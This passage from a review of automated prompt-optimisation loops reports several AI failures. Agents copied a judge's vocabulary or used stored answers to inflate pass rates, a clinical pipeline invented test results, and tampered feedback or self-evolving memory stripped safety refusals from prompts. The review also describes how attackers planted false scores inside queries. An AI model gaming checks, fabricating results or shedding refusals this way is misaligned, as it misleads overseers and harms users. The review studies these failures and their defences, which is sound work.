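In another case, a program that turned reviewers' comments into labels marked each contract as compliant unless it found a particular string. One contract lacked tax clauses that the law required, and the agent correctly flagged it. The wrong label made this look like a false alarm, so the loop deleted the tax rules from the prompt. Melcer and colleagues found little harm from false answers, but their loops started with short, neutral prompts that had no specialist rules to lose. This label was wrong by accident, but someone who supplied false feedback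 deliberately could choose which rule to attack.

The third failure came from a judge that gave too much weight to certain words when it compared the agent's explanations with a reference explanation. The loop added a fixed introduction full of those words to every explanation, and the pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the agent became no more precise at finding defects. Some of the rise may come from a change in which cases were scored, because the two percentages probably cover different numbers of cases. In a suite of up to 100 cases, a rate of 23.1% requires the number of cases to be a multiple of 13, and 80.0% requires a multiple of 5. Only a suite of 65 cases could produce both, and none of Wahi's suites has 65.

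In some early runs, agents also had access to stored answers and scored 100% on suites where they otherwise passed 35% to 89% of cases.

Only the vocabulary failure came from a model's poor judgement. The parser and the wrong label could have misled a loop with no model judge. Those two failures are a better reason to test the whole scoring system carefully than to distrust language models in particular.

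### Six rounds of revising a judge

Wahi also tried to improve the code judge by revising its prompt. The table shows how often the judge's ratings matched the reference ratings for 54 code directories. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Round | Change to the judge's prompt | Exact matches (of 54) | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Tighter definitions to reduce leniency | 24 | 0.69 |
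| 3 | Maximum scores for code with memory leaks | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Maximum scores for a similar fault in interface code | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score, same rubric | 28 | 0.57 |

Wahi concludes that rewriting the rubric reached a plateau and that only the change of order helped. The explanation is that a judge that writes its score first then generates reasons to support it. This is plausible and resembles Zhou's result, in which a judge did better when it had to give an answer first. But the first five rounds differ by at most two directories, and the sixth beat the original by only three. Each round ran once, and a model, not a person, supplied the reference ratings for 39 of the 54 directories.

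Rewriting a rubric has worked elsewhere. *Automated Refinement of Essay Scoring Rubrics for Language Models via Reflect-and-Revise* (2025) repeatedly revised a scoring rubric using 200 human-marked essays, and the model's scores then matched the human marks more closely on both datasets. A rubric that started out minimal could end up better than a detailed one written by people.

### Separate roles and checks that outrank the judge

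Wahi's response was PROCTOR, a loop that splits the work so that no model can both propose a change and apply it. A critic diagnoses failures but isn't allowed to write prompt text. A rewriter drafts a change but can't test or apply it. A reviewer, which Wahi calls the Teacher, reads the draft and approves or rejects it. A coordinator runs the tests and applies approved changes. The critic, rewriter and reviewer have no tools and start each cycle with no memory of the last. Within a cycle, though, the rewriter keeps the reviewer's objections while it revises a rejected draft.

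Before the reviewer sees a draft, a program checks it against fixed rules. A draft normally may not add more than one example or make more than two edits to the instructions. It may not tell the task model to open files or run commands. The prompt must still be readable by the software and keep the same output format. If p is a proposed change to the current prompt S, the rule is

apply p only if M(p) = 1 and T(p) = 1

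keep p only if R(S ⊕ p) ≥ R(S)

M(p) is 1 if the draft passes the program's checks, T(p) is 1 if the reviewer approves it, and R is the pass rate on the training cases. A draft that fails the program's checks is rejected even if the reviewer approves it.

PROCTOR also sets aside some cases at the start of a run and never changes the split. The models that propose and review changes have no access to these cases, and the coordinator reads only the total pass rate on them, to detect overfitting. But seven of the ten suites had fewer than 20 cases, too few for PROCTOR to set any aside. In the largest suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on 81 training cases and 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. Wahi considers this the only result that supports a claim about new cases, although the held-out gain amounts to only two cases.

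The last safeguard, which Wahi calls a canary, is a test case that no honest system can pass. The idea came from a mistake in writing a test case, whose stored answer treated an ordinary full stop as a fatal contract violation. Sound analysis would never produce that answer, so an agent that gives it has probably obtained it some other way. A perfect score on a suite with a canary triggers an investigation. A canary can't detect every kind of reward hacking, because an agent that merely copies the judge's vocabulary would still fail the canary and so wouldn't be flagged.

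In about 50 iterations, Wahi recorded 13 rejections or reversions.

| Reason | Number |
|---|---|
| Pass rate fell after the change | 6 |
| Draft told the task model to read files or run commands | 3 |
| Draft added too many examples | 2 |
| Rubric replaced with a placeholder | 1 |
| Agent passed a case meant to be impossible | 1 |

Wahi credits all 13 to automatic checks, but the placeholder case appears to be the one that a human audit caught. The two drafts with too many examples may have followed the rewriter's instructions, which allowed three examples per cycle while the program allowed one. The six changes that were reversed had all passed the program's checks and won the reviewer's approval, yet one of them cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. Reading a draft didn't show how it would perform, so the loop had to test each new prompt by running it.

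The limit on edits has a similar weakness, because it controls the amount of new text and not the change in behaviour. In the follow-up paper, Wahi shows what a limit on behaviour would guarantee. If the judge's errors lie within a range of width M, then

change in average overestimate ≤ M·√(d/2)

where d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new distribution of answers has moved from the old one. With M = 1 and d = 0.02, the judge's average overestimate can change by at most 0.1. Counting edits gives no such guarantee. Even a limited shift can do harm if the judge already overrates a common answer. In a calculated example with five possible answers, the judge's average score rose from 0.75 to 0.87 while the true average fell from 0.31 to 0.04.

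The field study is one author's account of private systems that nobody else can examine. All the models came from one family, most suites were small, and most results came from single runs. Wahi did not run the same loop with and without the safeguards, so the 13 events show that there were sometimes problems for the safeguards to catch, but not how much the safeguards improved the final prompts.

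The rule for keeping a change also solves only part of the original problem, because it compares pass rates on the training cases, which depend on the same labels and, for many tasks, on a model judge. If the reviewer let through a prompt that copied the judge's vocabulary, its training pass rate would rise and the rule would keep it. A prompt that had lost its tax rules would also score better as long as the label stayed wrong. The held-out cases might not reveal either fault, because the same judge scores them and the same program may have produced their labels. Wahi says in the follow-up paper that new cases can expose memorised examples, but exposing a judge's bias takes a different evaluator. For the online shop, that could be a member of staff who reads replies from the old and new prompts without knowing which is which.

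## How errors spread through systems with several prompts

A staff member who reads a bad reply can say what is wrong with it, but if several prompts helped produce it, the loop must still identify which one to change. Suppose the online shop divides the work into three steps, each with its own prompt. The first step extracts the complaint from the customer's message, the second compares it with the order record and chooses a remedy, and the third writes the reply. If a reply offers a refund for a parcel that is only a day late, the first step may have recorded "late" as "lost", the second may have misapplied the refund policy, or the third may have invented the offer.

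In a loop like TextGrad, which passes criticism backwards from the final reply, the update at each step v is

g(v) = C(z(v), θ(v), g′)

θ′(v) = U(g(v), θ(v))

where z(v) is the step's output, θ(v) is its prompt, g′ is the feedback from later steps, C is the critic and U is the rewriter. By the time feedback reaches the shop's first prompt, it has passed through two other critiques, and a mistake in either can come with it.

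### Why blame is hard to assign

A critique of the final result doesn't identify the step that caused the error. *Joint Workflow and Prompt Optimization for User Behavior Simulation* (2026) therefore has a model read the critique once for each agent and extract only the parts about that agent's work. If there are none, the model returns "No specific issues."

Changing an early prompt also changes the inputs to the later ones (*MASPO*, 2026). Suppose the shop's second prompt has gained a rule to treat parcels labeled "lost" as late, to make up for the first step's mistake. Once a rewrite fixes the first prompt, that rule will deny refunds to customers whose parcels really are lost.

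Automated methods can trace a failure to its source only some of the time. *BLADE* (2026) compared its own method with seven others on five sets of failures in multi-agent systems. Its method did best, naming the right agent in 66.8% of cases on average and the right step in 57.6%. At that accuracy, a loop that always edited the blamed agent's prompt would edit the wrong one about a third of the time. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that blame is typically more ambiguous in longer runs, because symptoms appear further from the error that caused them. In *MAS-PromptBench*, Bai and Shi (2026) found that optimising such systems could raise scores by up to 24 points or lower them by up to 16, and misplaced blame may be one reason for the difference.

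### Feedback that grows or blurs on the way back

If the critic at each step passes on everything it received and adds its own comments, the feedback gets longer. If it summarises, details disappear. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Equilibrium Propagation for Deep Compound AI Systems*, call these problems exploding and vanishing textual gradients, after similar problems in training deep neural networks. Feedback explodes if keeping it useful over k steps takes at least

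B(k) ≥ c·γᵏ tokens, with γ > 1

and it vanishes if its specificity after k steps is at most

S(k) ≤ C·αᵏ, with α between 0 and 1

B and S are averages, and c and C are constants. Specificity runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the feedback guides a change. With γ = 1.5, the minimum length grows by a factor of 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58 over ten steps. With α = 0.8, at most 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11% of the specificity is left after those steps.

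These inequalities define the two failures but don't show that they occur in real pipelines. Chen and colleagues link the two by assuming that each step loses a fixed share of the useful information. A message must then be 1/αᵏ times as long to deliver the same amount, or about nine times as long in this example. The result depends on that assumption, which would not hold for a critic that copied a correction word for word and so lost nothing.

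One example is a pipeline that analyses a bug report, writes code, writes tests and validates the result. The correct fix is to change one line in a particular function from "while i >= k" to "while i > k". If every step adds context, the fix ends up somewhere in a long message that the earlier models may not process carefully. If every step shortens the message, the file name, line number and failing test drop out, and the first prompt may receive only advice to improve the algorithm's efficiency.

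Some loss of detail is useful in a prompt, though. A prompt that serves every bug report needs a general instruction, such as to check boundary cases, because the one-line fix would repair only one program. The summary in the example fails because it gives the wrong general lesson.

To measure the effect of depth, Chen and colleagues lengthened a four-module programming pipeline to as many as 20 modules by adding steps that reformatted code, improved its documentation or checked its style. TextGrad's feedback grew from about 2,000 tokens to more than 32,000. They describe the growth as roughly exponential, but the end points alone don't show whether it was. Five times as many modules produced about 16 times as much feedback, less than the 25 times that quadratic growth would have produced. Feedback grew by an average of about 19% per added module, a rate that would make it less than six times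 as long after ten steps, not 58 times.

When TextGrad summarised its feedback, the share of modules that improved their output fell from 36% in the shortest pipeline to 5% in the longest, or about one module in each. The added modules did cosmetic work and could hardly have caused a wrong result, so a low share isn't necessarily a fault. The results of a second test, which revised answers instead of prompts, are more worrying. On counting problems about nested containers, accuracy with summarised feedback fell from 84% at one level to 28% at five.

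### Local critiques and small edits

Chen and colleagues propose a remedy, Textual Equilibrium Propagation (TEP), that does not use the backward chain. Each module first gets its own critic, which scores the module's output on qualities such as clarity, completeness and format, and on the module's specific task. The module revises its output until the scores settle, only suggestions about style remain, or 20 rounds have passed.

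TEP then makes a small edit to each prompt toward the overall goal, such as "Encourage stricter boundary handling", and runs the system again. The critic compares the outputs with and without the edit, and a model combines the feedback from both stages into a change to the prompt. The loop keeps a change only if the score on a validation set doesn't fall. The feedback at each module stays about the same length however many modules there are. In the lengthened programming pipeline, the share of modules that improved fell only from 37% to 33%.

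The main comparison used ordinary pipelines with two to four prompts each.

| Method | Medical questions (accuracy) | Biomedical search (ranking score) | Multi-step questions (F1) | Programming (pass rate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 57.3 | 39.8 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| DSPy | 60.3 | 41.4 | 44.9 | 33.8 |
| TextGrad | 57.0 | 41.3 | 24.9 | 35.7 |
| TextGrad with summarisation | 56.1 | 40.7 | 24.1 | 35.1 |
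| TEP | 62.0 | 42.7 | 48.7 | 39.0 |

TEP scored highest on all four tasks, but its lead over TextGrad in programming is about two of the 70 test problems. Summarising made TextGrad 0.6 to 0.8 points worse on every task, a difference small enough to be chance.

Depth can't explain all of TEP's advantage, because these pipelines were short. TEP also beat TextGrad, by 44.5% to 41.0%, when each method revised answers to 200 science questions in a single step, so feedback had no chain to pass through. On the multi-step questions, TextGrad surprisingly scored 9 points below no optimisation. A loop that could return to its starting prompts would rarely lose so much, so TextGrad may have been a weak comparison in this setup.

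TEP did worse on the multi-step questions when either of its two stages was removed. Without the edits towards the overall goal, its score fell from 48.7 to 22.3, well below the score with no optimisation. Each module had improved by its own critic's standards, but the modules worked together worse than before. Without the local stage, the score fell to 36.8. In programming, removing the local stage lowered the score by only 2.7 points.

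### Separating local from upstream feedback

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TextResNet*, keep the backward chain but try to direct each complaint to the prompt that caused it. They describe three ways in which blame goes wrong:

- **Signal blockage:** the prompt at fault receives feedback too vague to act on. The shop's first prompt might get advice to "understand customers better" when it should stop recording late parcels as lost.
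- **Downstream over-correction:** a later prompt has to make up for an earlier error. The loop might tell the reply writer to correct remedies that it has no means of checking.
- **Upstream pollution:** a later error leads to a change in an earlier prompt that was working.

In TextResNet, each step adds its result to a shared record without overwriting earlier results. As feedback passes backward through the steps, a model divides the feedback at each step into a local part, about what the step did with its input, and an upstream part, about the input itself. If the fault is purely local, the step sends back a stop signal and the earlier prompts don't change. If it is purely upstream, the loop doesn't change the local prompt.

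One test question asked which truck engine Chevrolet also used in some of its cars. The answer was the Big Block, but the system named a small-block V8. By the time TextGrad's feedback reached the step that chose search terms, it had become "Improve retrieval of Chevrolet engine types". TextResNet's feedback called for a search for "Chevrolet Big Block heavy-duty engine". That search term would be useless in a prompt for other questions, so the rewriter has instructions to turn such feedback into general rules without the names.

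Huang and colleagues use a simple model to argue that stop signals keep irrelevant feedback under control. If each step adds noise with variance σ², the total after L steps is Lσ². If each step also blocks the noise with probability p, the total approaches

σ²(1 − p) / p

With p = 0.5, this is σ² at any depth, compared with 20σ² after 20 steps without stop signals. But the model includes only noise, and a mistaken stop signal also blocks a valid complaint. If that happened at 10% of steps, only 35% of valid complaints would get through ten steps, and the vanishing problem would return.

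Four annotators labelled feedback from 50 optimisation runs. They judged about 25% of TextGrad's messages to be specific and sent to the right prompt, compared with about 85% of TextResNet's. In another test, Huang and colleagues swapped the first step's outputs between questions, and the critic at the last step correctly identified its input as the problem 96% of the time. This figure doesn't contradict BLADE's lower ones, because text about a different question is much easier to spot than an ordinary mistake.

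The next table shows the effect of adding TextResNet's parts to TextGrad one after another.

| Version | Multi-step questions (F1) | Programming (pass rate) |
|---|---|---|
| TextGrad | 24.9 | 35.7 |
| With the shared record | 32.2 | 36.1 |
| With feedback also divided | 36.7 | 36.5 |
| With stop signals also added | 37.7 | 36.7 |
| With prompts also chosen by number of local complaints | 46.2 | 37.9 |

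The stop signals added little. The largest gain on the multi-step questions came from the last change, which makes the loop more likely to edit the prompt with the most local complaints. This change requires the feedback to be divided first, so the table doesn't show its effect alone.

TextResNet scored 1.0 to 2.5 points below TEP on the four tasks in the main comparison. The two papers share two authors and report identical figures for TextGrad, so they are not independent evidence that TextGrad fails. Huang and colleagues caution that depth alone doesn't predict the benefit. TextResNet's gain over TextGrad was smallest on biomedical search, where two scoring steps work largely independently before a final step combines their results.

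### Naming the faulty step before editing

Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *JUDGEFLOW*, assign blame across many failures before changing anything. After each failed run, a model ranks the system's blocks by responsibility, with 1 for the most responsible. JudgeFlow adds up each block's ranks,

R(k) = r(k,1) + r(k,2) + … + r(k,T)

where r(k,i) is the rank of block k in failure i and T is the number of failures. It then edits the block with the lowest total. If the shop's three steps received ranks of 1, 2 and 3 in one failure, 2, 1 and 3 in another, and 1, 3 and 2 in a third, their totals would be 4, 6 and 8, and the loop would edit the first step.

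Adding up the ranks can't correct a judge that consistently attributes errors to the wrong step. Some block will also always rank first, even when the label is wrong or the fault lies in how two blocks fit together.

JudgeFlow averaged 82.2% on four mathematics and programming benchmarks, compared with 80.8% for the best rival. Assigning blame cost about $0.01 per round, compared with $0.45 for running the tests. How much the blame contributed is less clear, because Ma and colleagues tested this only by comparing JudgeFlow with AFlow, an earlier method that lacks both the judge and the blocks it ranks. JudgeFlow can also add or remove blocks, so its gains don't come from prompt changes alone. In their example from grade-school mathematics, the judge blamed the block that drafted solutions, and the optimiser left that block unchanged but added a new one after it to refine the drafts.

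### Edits that break the connection between steps

The surrounding program, as well as the model, can depend on parts of a prompt. In *Control-Data Flow Separation*, Zhang, Murtaza and colleagues (2026) studied a system for reviewing scientific papers in which a leader assigns sections to three workers. The leader states its next action and the recipient in a fixed format, which a program reads to decide which model to call. When TextGrad rewrote the prompts, it also changed the format instructions. The program could no longer read the leader's messages, and the share of runs that finished properly fell to zero. The same thing happened with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

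Their remedy puts the format instructions in a part of the prompt that the rewriter can't edit. The program checks each message against a list of allowed values and asks again if one is invalid. With this protection, every run finished properly, and the reviews scored 44.4%, up from 31.0% with the original prompts. In a smaller test with 12 papers, protected optimisation helped the Anthropic and Google models, but the OpenAI models scored 42.2% with it and 43.4% with the original prompts. The protection prevents a breakdown, but the edits can still be unhelpful. An acceptance rule that ran the whole system before keeping an edit would also reject a prompt that produced no usable reviews.

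Prompts may also need to agree on matters that no program checks, such as how to report conflicting evidence. If each agent's prompt has its own version of such a rule, an edit to one can make it inconsistent with the others. *CEPO* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) puts these rules in a single prompt that every agent receives and keeps each agent's own instructions separate. The loop edits one prompt at a time and chooses versions by the whole system's score. On questions about long documents, accuracy was 54.1% without optimisation and 57.9% with an ordinary optimiser. Separating shared rules from individual instructions raised it to 58.6%, and giving the rewriter different guidance for each kind of prompt raised it to 61.0%.

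### When the best parts make a worse system

Scoring each step separately would avoid the need to work out which step caused an error, but good separate scores don't guarantee a good final result. Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems*, using records of 2,400 patients who had one of four abdominal conditions. They divided diagnosis into ordering tests, interpreting laboratory results and naming the condition. On half the cases, apart from a few used for development, they compared eight models at each task and picked the best: GPT-4o for ordering tests, GPT-4.1 for interpretation and Gemini 2.0 Flash for diagnosis. They chose among models rather than rewriting prompts, so the study applies to prompt loops only by analogy.

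The combination of best parts correctly diagnosed 67.7% of the patients in the other half. The best of the other multi-agent systems reached 77.4%, and the best single model, doing all three tasks, reached 75.6%. Part of the gap could be the winner's curse, since 77.4% was the highest of many scores on the same cases. But the combination beat only two of the 25 other multi-agent systems.

Most failures occurred when one model handed over to the next. GPT-4o sometimes stopped ordering tests too early. Gemini then tried to order more, which its role didn't allow, and invented the results. The system made up test results in 165 of the 1,190 cases. The best multi-agent system, which used Gemini for the first two tasks and GPT-4o for diagnosis, made up results in five.

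The measure used to choose the model for ordering tests probably contributed. It was the share of recommended kinds of test that a model covered, divided by the number of tests the model ordered, so it rewarded ordering few tests. Across all 34 systems, Bedi and colleagues found almost no correlation between this ratio and diagnostic accuracy (−0.06). A loop that rewrote the test-ordering prompt to raise the ratio could do so by making the model order even fewer tests, which would leave the diagnosing model with less information.

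## Tampered feedback and the loss of safety behaviour

Suppose the online shop lets customers rate its replies and feeds the ratings into its prompt loop. Fraudsters give top marks to every reply that grants a refund without proof of purchase. The critic infers that customers value quick refunds, and the rewriter adds a rule to stop asking for proof. The rule now affects replies to every customer. It also affects later critiques, because the critic takes the current prompt as input and will mark a request for proof as a mistake. Honest customers may like quick refunds too, so their ratings could also support the rule. Blocking the fraudsters later does not remove the rule from the prompt.

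A long run will probably take in some false feedback even if it is rare. If a share q of all cases is false and each of n cycles reads m cases, the chance of reading at least one false case is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿᵐ

With q = 1% and ten cases per cycle, the chance of at least one false case is about 10% in a single cycle and 99% over 50 cycles. Many false cases may have no effect, but accepting a single harmful rule can be enough to weaken safety behaviour.

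An attacker can also make all the false feedback favour the same change, whereas the false answers in Melcer and colleagues' experiments had no common direction.

### Altered queries and altered scores

In *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) tested how far an attacker could push a prompt loop towards unsafe behaviour. Their attacker can't change the models or the loop's code, but can submit queries that the loop learns from and, in some tests, can control the score. Both kinds of access are plausible, since a company may optimise a prompt on customer messages that, for privacy reasons, its staff don't read, or may get its scores from an outside service.

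In most tests, GPT-4.1 was both the task model and the rewriter. TextGrad ran for 50 cycles, starting from the prompt "You are a helpful assistant." The training queries were harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark. The table shows how many of 300 other harmful requests the model fulfilled. Zhao and colleagues report the worst prompt from each run because a user might stop the loop at any point.

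| Score used by the loop | Tampering | Fulfilled at the start | Fulfilled with the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Harmful queries only | 7% | 5% |
| Helpfulness, from another scoring model | Harmful queries only | 8% | 24% |
| Correctness | Harmful queries only | 8% | 27% |
| Harmfulness, presented as helpfulness | Score replaced | 7% | 54% |
| Helpfulness | False scores inside the queries | 7% | 30% |
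| Correctness | False scores inside the queries | 8% | 56% |
| Helpfulness | The same, but with 90% mostly harmless queries | 8% | 18% |

With the first helpfulness score, harmful queries made the prompt safer. After the first batch, the rewriter added an instruction to refuse such requests. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this score already penalises harmful answers. The next two scores separate usefulness from safety more strictly, and the model became less safe with them even though nobody had tampered with the scores.

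Replacing the score had a much larger effect. The rewriter still had instructions to aim for helpfulness, but the scores it received measured harm, and its prompts came to discourage refusals. Trace, another optimiser, gave nearly the same result (53%). In the 2026 version of the paper, Zhao and colleagues added a test with GPT-5.1 in both roles, and the rate rose from 1% to 24%.

They conclude that prompt loops are far more vulnerable to altered feedback than to altered queries, but this depends on what the queries contain. False scores hidden in the queries, combined with the correctness score, did as much damage as full control of the real score.

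Each result comes from one run, and choosing the worst of 50 prompts can exaggerate a rise. That choice can't explain the largest rises, because even the worst prompt in the first row fulfilled only 5% of the requests. The last row is harder to interpret, since no run used the same mixture of queries without the false scores.

The proposed defence marks where each query begins and ends, so that the rewriter can tell a customer's text from real feedback. It lowered the worst rate under the false-score attack from 30% to 15%, and the average helpfulness score returned from 0.57 to 0.61, its level without the attack. Zhao and colleagues call the defence nearly a "free lunch". It adds little overhead, but 15% is still twice the starting rate, and they didn't test it against an attacker who adapts to the markers. The markers also don't help if the attacker controls the real score. For that case,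 Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing several independent scores and investigating large disagreements, but they haven't tested this.

### Losing refusals without an attacker

A loop can lose safety behaviour even if all its queries are harmless. When every case in the selection set is a legitimate task, an instruction to refuse dangerous requests never raises the score, and may lower it if the model refuses a harmless task by mistake. A rewrite that drops the instruction will therefore score the same or slightly better.

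Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured losses of safety behaviour in agents that change their own memory, workflow, tools or weights. They call the problem misevolution. The memory experiments are the closest to prompt rewriting, because the agent reads its memory along with its instructions. In one, a programming agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds fixing software and saving the strategies it had learned. With those strategies in its context, the agent refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, compared with 99.4% before. The share of harmful requests it carried out rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. This comparison doesn't show whether particular strategies weakened the refusals or whether any long block of coding advice would have done so.

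Memory can also change behaviour suddenly. In a customer service simulation by Shao and colleagues, an agent's safety was stable for 50 rounds but had collapsed by round 60. Between those rounds, the agent granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began to associate refunds with good ratings. The researchers used only ten test queries at each check, so the size of the collapse is uncertain. When models retrained their own weights, by contrast, safety declined gradually.

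In another experiment, an optimiser called AFlow rewrote an agent's workflow, the sequence of steps it follows, to raise its score on programming problems. The agent's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The final workflow wrote three answers and combined them into one, which looked harmless, but the combining step tended to favour the most detailed answer, which is rarely a refusal. If each answer is independently a refusal with probability 0.363, and the workflow refuses only when all three are refusals, the expected refusal rate is 0.363³ ≈ 4.8%. This is close to the measured rate, though some of the match may be luck, because answers to the same request are unlikely to be independent.

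### Security flaws in repeatedly revised code

Studies of programming have found similar losses when a model revises its output rather than its prompt. Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, took ten programs with no known security flaws and had GPT-4o revise each one ten times in a row. The first revisions averaged 2.1 flaws per program, and those from rounds 8 to 10 averaged 6.2. Requests for new features produced 158 flaws in total, requests for efficiency 124, vague requests for improvement 67, and requests for better security 38. Shukla and colleagues also report a 37.6% rise in critical flaws after five rounds, but the baseline for this rise is unclear because the original programs had no known flaws.

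Programs that start without known flaws can only stay the same or get worse. *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion* (2025) started with ordinary model-written code, about a quarter to a third of which was insecure, and had models review its security. The share of secure programs rose by 6.0 percentage points in the first round, 1.7 in the second and 1.0 in the third, but later rounds sometimes undid earlier repairs. Revision can help or harm, depending partly on the starting code and the request.

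An obvious safeguard is to reject any revision that adds a flaw. *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 24 programs, also with ten rounds of revision. Without any safeguard, a scanner for known patterns of insecure code found more flaws at the end than at the start in 43.7% of GPT-4o's runs. Chen and colleagues then compared several acceptance rules using GPT-5 Nano. Claude Opus 4.5, which had no part in accepting revisions, reviewed the first and last versions for weakened defences that the scanner might miss.

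| Acceptance rule | Runs with more serious flaws, by scanner | Runs with more hidden weaknesses, by model review |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 12.5% |
| No new flaws found by the scanner | 0.0% | 20.8% |
| All software tests pass | 10.4% | 22.9% |
| Both | 0.0% | 12.5% |
| Full SCAFFOLD-CEGIS system | 0.0% | 2.1% |

In one case, a user asked for simpler code and the model deleted a function that checked users' input. The scanner found nothing wrong, because the remaining code matched no known pattern. The full system would reject this change. It makes a list of protective functions and checks in advance, and a program verifies that each revision still contains them. It also runs the scanner and the tests, limits the size of each change, and tells the model why earlier attempts failed.

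Chen and colleagues argue that the scanner gave a false sense of security, and that passing it may have led the model to attempt larger changes. The evidence for this is weak. The percentages fit 96 runs per rule, so hidden weaknesses increased in 20 runs with the scanner and 12 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding the software tests brought the number back to 12. The fall to two runs with the full system is much harder to attribute to chance, but that system completed only 77% of the requested changes. Chen and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed, but reported only the scanner's results for those versions, so it isn't clear how much the list of protected elements contributed to the fall.

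### Protected parts of a prompt

A prompt can also have protected sections that the rewriter can't edit. Acharya, Studans and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SPLICE*, using a task in which the model graded the sentiment of short texts. The prompt also contained seven fixed clauses, one of which told the model to escalate any text that mentioned "film" or "movie". This clause applied to 26% of the examples. The loop's score counted only correct grades, so the model lost points when it followed the clause.

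Acharya and colleagues compared one prompt in which clauses were protected with three in which the rewriter could edit them. The editable versions scored about 10 points higher on sentiment, but about 17 points lower on a measure that also took the clauses into account. One of the three included an instruction not to edit the clauses, but this didn't protect the one kind that lowered the score. The other kinds survived in every version.

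Protection is therefore most useful for the rules that cost the most to keep. Acharya and colleagues derive an upper limit on that cost:

F(best unrestricted prompt) − F(best prompt with protected sections) ≤ (1/γ) · ΣGᵢ

F is the expected score, and Gᵢ is the most that rewriting protected section i alone could add to the starting prompt's score. The number γ is lower when edits add more to the score together than separately. If one protected section could add 5 points and γ is 0.5, protecting it lowers the score by at most 10 points. Acharya and colleagues have no way to estimate γ for a real prompt, so developers can't yet use the formula to predict how much protection will lower the score.

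Protecting the text didn't fully preserve the behaviour. The model obeyed the protected clause 96.5% of the time under the starting prompt, but only 66.8% under the optimised one, which still contained the clause word for word. Nobody knows which of the surrounding edits weakened it. An observation by Wahi suggests that position and stated priority matter. A prompt told a model to use tools it didn't have, and the model didn't follow an instruction further down to ignore that command. The instruction worked only when it came first in its section and said explicitly that it took priority. Protection worked better for the format instructions in the paper-reviewing system described earlier, where a program also checked every message.

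*SkillOpt* (2026) protects part of an agent's instruction file from ordinary edits, but a slower process can still rewrite that part after each pass through the training data if the rewrite passes a test on separate examples. This setup was designed to keep learning stable. If the test measures only task success, it wouldn't stop the slower process from removing a safety rule that lowers task success.

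### Testing behaviour and reviewing changes

A rule in the prompt can lose its effect while its wording stays the same, so the acceptance rule also needs to test behaviour. A few test cases are enough to detect a large loss. At the programming agent's final refusal rate of 54.4%, the chance of refusing all of ten harmful requests is 0.544¹⁰, or about 0.2%. Detecting a small loss takes far more cases, since an agent whose refusal rate has fallen from 99% to 95% would still refuse all ten about 60% of the time.

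Safety cases also need a limit of their own, because a total score can hide lost refusals behind gains on ordinary messages. A preservation set would help only if it included cases where refusal is the right answer. *CAPO* (2026) gives each requirement, such as following a safety policy, its own limit and a weight λ that changes during the run. In the standard form of this method, the update is

λ ← max(0, λ + η(c − b))

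where c is the measured rate of violations, b is the limit and η controls how fast the weight changes. The weight grows for as long as the prompt breaks the limit, so further violations cost more. But the method can't protect a behaviour that nobody measures.

Reminders are simpler, but in two cases they restored only about a quarter of the lost refusals. Shao and colleagues told the programming agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decisions, which raised the refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%. A safety reminder in AFlow's combining step raised it from 5.6% to 13.1%. For agents that write their own tools, Shao and colleagues propose scanning each new tool for flaws and having a model check it again before reuse, but they tested neither step.

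The case for human review rests mostly on judgement. Shukla and colleagues recommend that a developer review the code between revisions and that a model make no more than three revisions in a row without review, but they tested neither recommendation. A human audit did, however, catch the prompt with no rubric in Wahi's prototype.

The worst prompts in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues openly discouraged refusals, so a reviewer would probably notice them. Reading the text would help less with AFlow's harmless-looking workflow, or with a protected clause that the model had begun to ignore. To catch those problems, a reviewer would need to compare the system's responses to harmful requests before and after each change.

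## When repeated rewriting helps and when it does not

Checking that each new version of the prompt still produces the right refusals and hasn't broken cases that used to work takes time and test data, so it is worth doing only if the loop is likely to improve the prompt. In published results, some loops raised accuracy by more than 10 points, even with strong models, while others produced prompts that did no better than the originals.

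### The strongest results

Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on six benchmarks, covering questions that require several documents, competition mathematics, following precise instructions and protecting private data. They compared it with other prompt optimisers and with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that adjusts a model's weights according to its scores. GRPO learned from 24,000 runs of each task, while GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051. The table shows average test scores.

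| Method | Qwen3 8B | GPT-4.1 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Starting prompts | 45.2 | 53.0 |
| GRPO | 48.9 | not tested |
| MIPROv2 | 47.8 | 58.7 |
| TextGrad | not tested | 59.1 |
| GEPA | 54.9 | 65.2 |

GRPO did better than GEPA on only one benchmark, a set of competition mathematics problems, where GRPO scored 38.0% and GEPA scored 32.0%. Much of the benefit of GEPA's prompts also carried over to another model. Prompts written for Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9.0 points.

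The rule for choosing which prompt to rewrite made a large difference. On four of the benchmarks with Qwen3 8B, GEPA gained 12.4 points, but a version that always rewrote the highest-scoring prompt gained 6.1. On the benchmark for following precise instructions, that version finished 6.5 points below the starting prompt.

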